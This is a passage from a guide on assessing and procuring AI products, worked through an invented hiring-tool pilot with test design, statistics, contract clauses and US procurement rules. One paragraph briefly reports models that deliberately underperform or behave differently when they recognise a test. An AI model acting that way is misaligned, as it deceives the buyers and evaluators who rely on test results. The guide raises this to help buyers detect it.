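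The pilot still needed considerable trust in Google, which owned the model and the cloud and whose services signed and verified the attestation. Some of the code was proprietary, so the testers couldn't inspect all of it, and the nonprofit evaluator AVERI accepted this limitation. The method also needs to work for larger models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), GPU enclaves did not yet support work spread across several GPUs, which the largest models need.

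*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined what Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offer customers. Three of the four had tools for running tests and reporting the results, but none signed the results cryptographically. Ansari puts signed results and *zero-knowledge proofs* in a category that usually means five to ten years of further work. Zero-knowledge proofs are a purely mathematical way to show that a secret model produced a given output, and they are still far too slow for large models. The Google pilot, two months later, makes the estimate for signed results look a little pessimistic.

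Buyers can already get a more modest form of verification. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that attests which versions of the model, its supporting software and its standing instructions it has approved. This helps a buyer confirm what it is using. A small hiring-tool vendor is unlikely to offer even this, and an attested score would prove only that somebody ran the test as described. If Epic had run its original sepsis test in an enclave, buyers could have confirmed that the test produced the reported 0.76 to 0.83, but not that the model would do as well in their own hospitals.

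### The employer's own test

Suppose the vendor accepts the joint test on the employer's past applicants. The following figures are invented.

The employer first has to decide what counts as a failure. The tool can miss a strong applicant or put forward a weak one. Missing a strong applicant is worse, because recruiters will soon notice a weak applicant on the shortlist but will never see the strong one who was left off. Epic's experience is a reason not to define "strong" as "shortlisted at the time". The employer asks two experienced recruiters to read each CV without seeing the tool's ranking or the original decision, and a third to settle disagreements. At five minutes per CV, reading 200 CVs takes each of the two about 17 hours.

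Next, the employer draws 200 applicants at random from the past year for the jobs where it plans to use the tool, because picking memorable cases would fill the sample with unusual people. If the vendor's limitations page warns about long career breaks, the employer can add 50 such CVs and report them separately so they don't distort the main result. The cases should also be new to the vendor. TAIRC cites US government purchasing guidance that tells federal agencies to use their own data, which should be similar to what the system will handle in use and unavailable to the vendor. In a joint test the vendor may have to process the CVs, but the employer can withhold the panel's verdicts until it has the rankings.

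The pass mark has to be in writing before anyone sees a result, or a team that likes the product may find a reason to accept a lower score. In this case, the tool must find at least 70% of the strong applicants and do about as well overall as the employer's present screening. The employer also decides in advance to run one larger test if the result is unclear. Repeating the test until the tool passes would mislead the buyer in the same way as the Chatbot Arena trick.

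The employer then keeps the tool's version fixed, records it along with the underlying language model, settings and date, and runs every CV within a few days. Running 20 of them again at the end will show whether the results have changed, either because the vendor altered something or because the tool gives different answers to the same CV.

Finally, the buyer compares the tool with its current screening process, using the recruiters' original decisions on the same 200 applicants. The panel judged 40 of them strong.

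| | Tool | Original recruiter | Rejecting everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, out of 200 | 168 (84%) | 172 (86%) | 160 (80%) |
| Strong applicants found, out of 40 | 24 | 30 | 0 |
| Others put forward, out of 160 | 16 | 18 | 0 |

The 84% comes from only 200 people, and another 200 would have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The quick formula is

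p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share the tool got right and n is the number of cases. Here it gives 84% plus or minus 5 points. A slightly better formula, the Wilson interval, gives about 78% to 88%. The claimed 90% is outside that range, so the employer can conclude that the tool is less accurate on its applicants than the vendor advertised.

The vendor may still be honest. Its applicants came from other firms, and accuracy depends partly on how many applicants are strong. Here the tool found 60% of the strong applicants and correctly turned down 90% of the rest. At those rates, it would be right 87% of the time in a pool where one applicant in ten is strong, which accounts for half of the gap.

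The second row matters more to the decision. The tool is nearly as accurate as the recruiter overall, but it missed 16 of the 40 strong applicants, while the recruiter missed 10. The tool found 60%, below the pass mark of 70%. With so few strong applicants, the 95% interval runs from 45% to 74%, so the tool's true rate might meet the mark. The employer planned for an unclear result like this, and the larger test should include many more strong applicants.

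The number of cases controls how much a test can tell anyone. If a tool is right 84% of the time in the test, the interval looks like this:

| Cases | Right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42 | 71% to 92% |
| 200 | 168 | 78% to 88% |
| 400 | 336 | 80% to 87% |
| 1,000 | 840 | 82% to 86% |

Fifty cases would not have been enough to reject the vendor's claim of 90%. Going from 400 cases to 1,000 narrows the range by only about three points, and few buyers would find that worth the recruiters' time.

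Measuring results by group takes many more people. Suppose the 200 were half men and half women, and the tool put forward 24 men and 16 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.67, below the 0.8 rule of thumb, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.2, so the result is consistent with both serious bias against women and no bias at all. If the same rates held for 2,000 applicants, the interval would be 0.56 to just under 0.80, and the employer would have good evidence that the ratio is below 0.8. The larger test takes little work because the employer only needs to know whom the tool puts forward, and nobody has to judge the CVs.

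A gap in selection rates could reflect differences in the applicants' experience. The employer can check by submitting the same CV twice with only the name changed. If the scores differ, the name is affecting them, but even if they match, the tool could still be reacting to something correlated with sex, such as a career break.

### What testing can't settle

Testing the tool on applicants won't show where its training data came from. The tool could pass every test and still have learned from CVs that the vendor had no right to reuse. The employer needs documents about the data's source, or a promise from the vendor that it can enforce.

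Rare failures are hard to catch too. Suppose the tool occasionally can't read a file and gives the applicant the lowest score, but this never happened in 300 test CVs. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So the employer can be fairly confident only that the rate is below 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives this limit approximately. If 10,000 people apply each year, a 1% rate would mean 100 of them rejected unread. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean cases, so it is usually better to add a check for failures like this, such as having a person look at every CV that gets the lowest possible score.

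A test also covers only the version tested. Epic's two sepsis models had nearly the same name but performed very differently in the same hospitals. The buyer may not learn of a change from the documentation, since Mamirov and colleagues found that developers rarely revise it after major updates to a model. The employer should keep a set of marked CVs that the vendor has never seen and run them through the system after every update. It can do this only if its contract allows testing.

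The hardest case is a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations as one way an audit can go wrong. A tool that only ranks CVs is unlikely to do this, but buyers of AI agents should take it seriously. A vendor's staff could also give trial customers a better version than paying ones. Test cases that look exactly like ordinary work make it harder for either the model or the vendor to treat a test differently.

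The best protection is to run the tool on live applications for a month or two while recruiters work as usual, without seeing its rankings. A recruiter who knows the tool ranked someone first will find it hard to judge that person independently. The sepsis study at four health systems had a similar problem, because doctors could see the model's alerts. An alert may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that the researchers then used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was.

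## Choosing terms, limits or refusal

A buyer will usually still have gaps in its information after asking questions and running tests. The employer in the invented case may never learn which four clients supplied the shortlists behind the ranking tool, and no test can show how next year's version will behave. The employer can buy the tool anyway, buy it for a narrower use, pilot it first, buy it with protection in the contract, or refuse it. Many sensible purchases combine these options, such as a pilot followed by a contract that covers what the pilot couldn't test.

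### Which gaps each choice can repair

Buying the product as offered makes sense when no likely answer to the open question would change the decision. If a tool drafts meeting notes and the person who ran the meeting corrects every draft, the buyer can accept a sparse description of the training data.

Narrowing the tool's use limits the damage a hidden fault can do, though the buyer still won't know whether the fault exists. If the employer uses the ranking only to set the order in which recruiters read every CV, a biased ranking would delay some applicants instead of rejecting them. This works only if the employer can enforce the limit, for example by hiding the scores and keeping each vacancy open until someone has read every CV. National Law Review's *Pre-Contract Due Diligence and Operational Safeguards for AI Vendor Engagements* (2026) recommends usage policies like this when a buyer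 can't change the tool or the contract, as with most off-the-shelf products.

A pilot gives the buyer the test results that the vendor didn't provide, but only for the version tested, and it can't show where the training data came from.

Contract terms can move part of the cost of a problem to the vendor. A *warranty* is a promise that a stated fact is true, and the buyer can claim compensation if it is false. An *indemnity* is a promise to pay particular losses, usually the cost of claims that other people bring against the buyer. Both are suitable when documentation doesn't show whether training data was used lawfully. If a publisher sues the employer over articles used without a licence to train the language model, the vendor can pay the employer's legal fees and any settlement. The indemnity doesn't make the use lawful, so in Europe the employer must still assess for itself how the developer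 obtained any personal data.

Indemnities do much less to protect applicants. If the tool wrongly ranks a woman low, she doesn't get the job, and any payment from the vendor goes to the employer. Most people in her position will never find out, so they won't sue and the vendor will pay nothing. The employer remains liable to those who do sue, whatever its contract with the vendor says. The employer should not accept an indemnity in place of results by group.

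A buyer should refuse when the documentation gap concerns a serious harm that the buyer can't test for, limit or reverse. Some organisations decide in advance when to refuse. The form from the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics prohibits agencies from making or approving decisions with a system that can't explain its results. It also instructs them not to proceed if the vendor may train its models on state data without clear limits.

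| Gap | Choice that helps most | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| No test on cases like the buyer's | Pilot | Rare failures and later versions |
| Vendor lists no limitations | Pilot, then narrower use | Weak spots the pilot missed |
| Unknown source of training data | Warranty and indemnity | The buyer's own legal duties; a vendor too small to pay |
| No commitment about updates | Notice, retesting and a right to leave | Changes nobody notices |
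| Results by group refused | Pilot with enough applicants, otherwise refusal | Bias in groups too small to measure |
| Vendor can't explain individual results | Narrower use with a person deciding, otherwise refusal | Recruiters who approve everything |

### Terms worth asking for

National Law Review suggests turning each finding into a contract term. For example, a weakness in the vendor's security would lead to a security commitment, and a limit on the model's performance would lead to a standard the product must meet before the buyer accepts it.

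The most useful *warranties* concern facts the vendor already knows. The employer could ask the vendor to warrant that it fine-tuned the model on shortlists from four clients and on no other hiring data, that those clients' contracts allowed this, and that in March it compared results for men and women on the version it is selling. A warranty that the tool is "free from bias" is hard to enforce unless the contract names a measure of bias and a threshold. A public agency can attach the vendor's completed FactSheet to the contract and have the vendor warrant the answers, which would probably make vendors answer more carefully.

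The vendor's response to a request for a warranty is also evidence. Grossman's 1981 paper on disclosure applies similar reasoning to warranties, which cost a seller little if its claim is true and a lot if it is false. But software vendors routinely refuse to warrant performance, so a refusal is weak evidence that the product is bad. It is still a good reason to ignore the advertised figure.

*Notice of model changes* matters because a change can make pilot results out of date. In September 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, published a contract clause for language models that covers such changes. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains that before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the old and new versions together, for at least 30 days for a major version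 and 15 for a minor one. If a change materially degrades performance or truthfulness or weakens safeguards, the contractor has seven days after identifying it to report it, so the agency may hear about the change only after it has affected the agency's work. Buyers should therefore also ask for advance notice and the right to return to the previous version.

The *right to test* should cover the product as the buyer's staff use it. The GSA clause lets the government run its own automated tests on the system as configured for its users. Zava would try this during the pilot, since testing a separate demonstration version may reveal little about the real service. A *right to audit*, which lets the buyer inspect the vendor's records, is less useful to a buyer with nobody qualified to read them. Such a buyer could instead ask for a copy of each new test report.

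For *record keeping*, the employer needs the tool's rankings, the version that produced each one, and the recruiter's final decision. The contract should set how long the vendor keeps these records and require it, on request, to stop deleting them.

*Exit terms* let the buyer leave without losing its records or paying for years it won't use. They should allow termination if the product fails a retest and require the return and deletion of data. The GSA clause requires contractors to delete government data, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", and to document the deletion. An employer whose vendor has trained a model on its CVs should want the same. Zava recommends asking before signing what the deletion record will look like, to check that it covers more than uploaded files.

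### What vendors agree to

There is little public evidence on which of these terms AI buyers obtain. World Commerce & Contracting, an association for contract managers, has long surveyed its members on the terms they negotiate most, and limitation of liability usually comes first. Vendors may therefore resist a higher liability cap more than a notice period or a right to test, though the surveys cover contracts in general.

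The GSA clause is a better test because its successive drafts are public. The March 2026 version met heavy opposition from industry. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June revision exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, capped one kind of liability, and required GSA to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed several changes but still objected to the terms on data and intellectual property and to duties it thought developers of open-weight models couldn't meet.

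The final version relaxed contractors' obligations further but also gave the government more control. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors now have to make only "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually, and that decommissioning costs for a contractor terminated for cause are capped at 25% of the affected order. But the government kept the right to run its own assessments for bias, truthfulness and safety. It can also suspend use at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the problem. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley, says the clause overrides conflicting terms in a contractor's standard agreements.

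One of the world's largest buyers accepted weaker promises about quality and limited compensation, but kept its rights to check, to be told about changes and to stop. A private buyer should not expect better promises and should focus on securing those rights. The clause took effect on 19 October and formal rulemaking is still to come, so nobody yet knows how well it works.

### The US budget office's memos

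Federal agencies also work under two memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The first, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (April 2025), covers solicitations issued from the end of that September. Agencies must test proposed systems as far as practicable before choosing one. Their contracts must let them keep evaluating the system afterwards, and vendors must give them the access and time to do so. If an agency lets the vendor run the tests, it must ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, where practicable. OMB encourages but does not require agencies to demand a return to the previous version when a new one falls short. The memo exempts common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors. The GSA clause now expressly covers AI-enabled document tools.

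A companion memo covers "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is the main basis for decisions about someone's access to employment. It would probably apply to a federal agency that relied on the ranking tool. Agencies must stop or pause high-impact AI that doesn't meet minimum practices, and they must publish any waivers with a justification, according to National Law Review. Private employers have no such duty, but an internal rule requiring a senior person to sign each exception and give reasons would serve much the same purpose.

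The second purchasing memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), is the closest thing to a federal minimum for documentation. Since December 2025, agencies buying a language model must request four things:

- the policy on acceptable use
- model, system or data cards
- guides for users
- a way to report bad outputs

An agency can ask for more, including the methods and results of bias tests and any changes a reseller has made to the developer's model. OMB also tells agencies to make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. Private buyers can do something similar by withholding the last instalment until the vendor delivers the missing document.

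The memo's purpose is narrow, however. It implements President Trump's order against "woke AI", and its two principles are truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A hiring-tool vendor could supply all four items without giving any results by sex or ethnicity. OMB also concedes that what a reseller can provide depends on whether the upstream developer is willing to help, and it advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where possible. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The US Department of Energy (DOE, 2026) added the memo's requirements to its purchasing policy in May. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

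### Can a government compel disclosure when it buys off the shelf?

Goodwin and Salem argue in Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* that memos like these can't solve the problem because of how agencies buy AI. Federal agencies must buy commercial products where suitable ones exist, and most AI purchases follow this route, under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). FAR's *12.212 Computer software* provides that sellers of commercial software generally don't have to supply technical information "not customarily provided to the public". Goodwin and Salem conclude that an agency can't use this route to force a vendor to reveal its training data or audit logs. That matters most when an agency uses AI to help write regulations, since courts require the agency to account for the factors it relied on. For such systems, they recommend negotiated procurement under Part 15, which is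 slower but lets the agency set its own terms.

They are probably right about training data. The argument is weaker for test results and testing rights. The rule prevents agencies from *requiring* uncustomary information, but an agency can still ask for it and prefer bidders that supply it. OMB's December memo allows this if the agency announces the criterion in its solicitation. GSA has also put testing rights and notice of changes into a clause for commercial AI products. The word "customarily" can also help the buyer. As more private customers demand a bias report, or a law like California's makes developers publish a document, vendors find it harder to call that document unusual.

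The wording may also change soon. GSA (2026) describes temporary model language for the FAR as already in effect, and Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* reports that a second batch of proposed permanent rules covers Part 12. An agency should check the current text before conceding the point to a vendor.

### Model clauses and the IEEE standard

Buyers rarely need to draft AI terms from scratch. *Contract clauses*, a guide from the public procurement nonprofit Open Contracting Partnership, lists several ready-made sets.

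The EU's model clauses, updated in 2025, are voluntary and meant for public buyers. They come in one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for everything else. The high-risk version follows the AI Act and requires the supplier to hand over technical documentation along with the instructions for use. A buyer whose vendor signs it gets documentation that the Act itself makes available only to authorities, and doesn't have to wait until December 2027. The clauses have to be attached to an ordinary contract because they don't cover payment, liability or intellectual property.

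The Australian government's clauses distinguish between a supplier that uses AI while providing another service and one that supplies an AI system. Buyers often overlook the first case. For example, a recruitment agency might use its own tool to rank applicants for an employer's vacancies, and the employer would not see the tool's documentation unless its contract with the agency required it.

The GovAI Coalition's vendor agreement is for US public agencies. The coalition's *Annual Report for 2025* describes it as a "legal addendum for AI systems", so an agency can attach it to a vendor's standard contract without rewriting that contract. Macasero's *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* reports that San Jose is turning the coalition into an independent nonprofit, so agencies should check that they have the latest version of the agreement.

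IEEE 3119, a 2025 standard from the engineering association IEEE, describes a process for public bodies that buy AI. The steps are defining the problem, planning, requesting bids, evaluating vendors and products, contracting, and monitoring the contract. The standard is most useful to an organisation that keeps discovering gaps after signing, because it moves evaluation earlier. A vendor can't comply with it on the buyer's behalf.

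For an off-the-shelf product, Open Contracting Partnership suggests comparing the vendor's licence with the buyer's requirements, and warns that unrealistic demands can prolong or end negotiations. A buyer that sends a five-person firm the full EU clauses for a note-taking tool is likely to have this problem.

### Models that banks can't inspect

For decades, banks have bought models with hidden workings to score borrowers or detect fraud. In April 2026 the main US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods as proprietary, but that the principles of risk management still apply. The bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance as well as it can, have someone inside or outside the bank validate it, and compare its predictions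 with what happened. If a bank has to use a model before validation is finished, it should tell those affected about the model's limitations and restrict its use or monitor it more closely.

A hiring team can do most of this by testing the tool against a panel of recruiters, both before the purchase and after it.

But regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, and they expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it probably wouldn't cover a bank's purchase of a tool built on a language model. According to KPMG, the regulators plan to ask for comments on AI models, including generative ones. In the 2011 version, regulators told banks to require evidence from vendors about how they had developed a model, and expected vendors to supply test results and state the model's limitations. The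 new version contains no such instruction, so a buyer who tells a vendor that "bank rules" require test reports is relying on guidance that regulators have withdrawn.

### Buyers without bargaining power

A firm of thirty people can't get a large vendor to rewrite its contract, and small vendors are in the same position with upstream developers. The law firm Fox Rothschild advises government contractors to demand from model developers the same documentation that agencies demand from them, but a small contractor has little hope of getting a leading developer to agree. GSA's clause allows for this when another company retires the underlying model. The contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make its best efforts to arrange access to the replacement.

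Small buyers can still ask for items that take the vendor almost no effort to provide, such as the model's name and version or an email whenever it changes. They can also check the upstream developer's public list of retirement dates themselves. Zava notes that Anthropic told developers on 30 September that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, which gave a buyer who was watching 61 days to test a replacement. Paying monthly costs more but makes leaving cheap, which may protect a small buyer better than a warranty it can't afford to enforce.

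A small buyer can also use a contract that a larger one has negotiated. The City of Santa Ana's *Knowledge Assistant Licensing Agreement* (2026) with the vendor Madison AI has an appendix that lets other entities use the contract. But a buyer that joins gets the same terms, including any omissions, so it should check that the contract includes testing and notice rights rather than assume the larger city secured them.

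If none of this is possible, a small buyer can still narrow the use or refuse. The employer might decide that it can't properly check a tool that ranks people, and buy one that schedules interviews instead.

### The sums for the ranking tool

The choice between buying, piloting and refusing depends on the risk and on what each outcome is worth. Suppose that a sound ranking tool would be worth $200,000 to the employer over the life of the contract, mainly in recruiters' time, and that one too biased to use would cost it $900,000 in legal expenses, lost staff and repeated hiring. A $40,000 pilot would pass 95% of sound tools and 20% of bad ones. These figures are illustrative. Refusing is worth $0, because the employer would keep its present screening.

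At a risk of 33%, the estimate after the vendor's brochure left out results by group, the averages are:

buy outright: (2/3 × $200,000) − (1/3 × $900,000) = −$167,000

pilot first: (2/3 × 95% × $200,000) − (1/3 × 20% × $900,000) − $40,000 = $27,000

Buying outright loses money on average, even though two-thirds of such tools are sound, because one bad purchase cancels the gain from four and a half good ones. The table uses the risks estimated earlier for different vendor responses.

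| Situation | Risk | Buy outright | Pilot first, buy if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor accepts a joint test | 18% | About $0 | $83,000 |
| Brochure silent, and many sound vendors are too | 33% | −$167,000 | $27,000 |
| Vendor refuses to send its March report | 43% | −$271,000 | −$9,000 |
| Brochure silent, and few sound vendors are | 69% | −$562,000 | −$106,000 |
| Vendor refuses both confidential offers | 75% | −$625,000 | −$128,000 |

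On these figures the employer should buy outright only if the risk of a bad tool is below about 7%, pilot first if it is between 7% and 41%, and refuse above that. At 69% the pilot isn't worth running, because the employer would have to refuse the tool whatever the result. A tool that passed would still have a 32% chance of being bad, and buying is better than refusing only when that chance is below 18%.

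The quality of the pilot matters as much as the risk. If the pilot passed 40% of bad tools instead of 20%, piloting at a 33% risk would lose $33,000 on average instead of gaining $27,000. A short trial in which a few recruiters say whether they like the product could easily pass that many.

By the same calculation, an ordinary contract helps little. Suppose the vendor caps its liability at $100,000, about a year's fees in this example, and the employer recovers the full amount whenever the tool is bad. Buying outright at a 33% risk would still lose $133,000 on average. Narrowing the tool's use helps more. If the tool only sets the order in which recruiters read every CV, it might gain $60,000 when sound and lose $90,000 when bad. The employer would then gain $10,000 on average at a 33% risk without any pilot, though it would still lose money at 69%.

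These figures leave out applicants who are harmed but never file a claim. An employer that cares about them should either use a figure higher than $900,000, which lowers the risk it can accept, or adopt a rule against using any tool with an unexplained gap between groups, however large the average gain.

In this case, the vendor accepted the joint test, which put the risk at 18% and made piloting the best choice. The first round, on 200 applicants, was inconclusive. Suppose the employer runs the larger test it had planned and the early pattern holds. The tool finds 122 of 200 strong applicants, or 61%, and the 95% interval (54% to 67%) is below the 70% pass mark. Among 2,000 applicants, women's selection rate is 0.67 times men's. If the employer treats this as a failed pilot, the risk rises from 18% to 78%. It then declines the tool and skips the live trial, which saves part of the $40,000.

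### What the file should record

Virginia's form is a good model for the final entry. The reviewer chooses approval, approval with conditions or refusal, lists any conditions and writes a justification, and named officials sign the form. The reviewer also records whether anyone has validated the vendor's performance figures. One possible answer is "relying on vendor claims", which makes the buyer aware that it is depending on unvalidated figures. If critical warranties are missing, the reviewer must write down what will protect the state instead.

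The employer's entry might look like this:

| Entry | What the employer writes |
|---|---|
| Product | Tool and version, underlying language model, dates of the tests |
| Use considered | Ranking applicants so that recruiters read only the top of the list |
| Gaps that remain | Names of the four clients (confidential); March comparison (withheld on legal advice) |
| What it asked and offered | Five questions, two confidential offers, with dates and replies |
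| Evidence | 61% of strong applicants found, against a pass mark of 70%; women selected at 0.67 of men's rate |
| Estimate | Risk of 18% before the test and 78% after, with the assumptions behind both |
| Decision | Declined for this use; name of the person who decided |
| Reopen if | The vendor releases a new major version, or supplies results by group for one |

The assumptions belong beside the estimate so that a colleague who thinks bad tools are rarer, or that a lawsuit would cost less, can redo the sums. For the March comparison, the employer records the vendor's stated reason, but no guesses about its motives.

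If the employer had bought the tool, the last row would be longer. The employer should review the purchase when the vendor or upstream developer announces a change, when the tool does worse on the test cases the employer kept, when a court or regulator rules against the developer, and when a manager wants to use the tool for a new kind of job. OMB likewise suggests that agencies set criteria in advance for retiring an AI system, such as rising costs or falling performance. The employer also needs a fixed review date, since slow changes may never trigger a review. The best date is a few months before the deadline for cancelling the renewal, when there is still time to repeat the test and leave.
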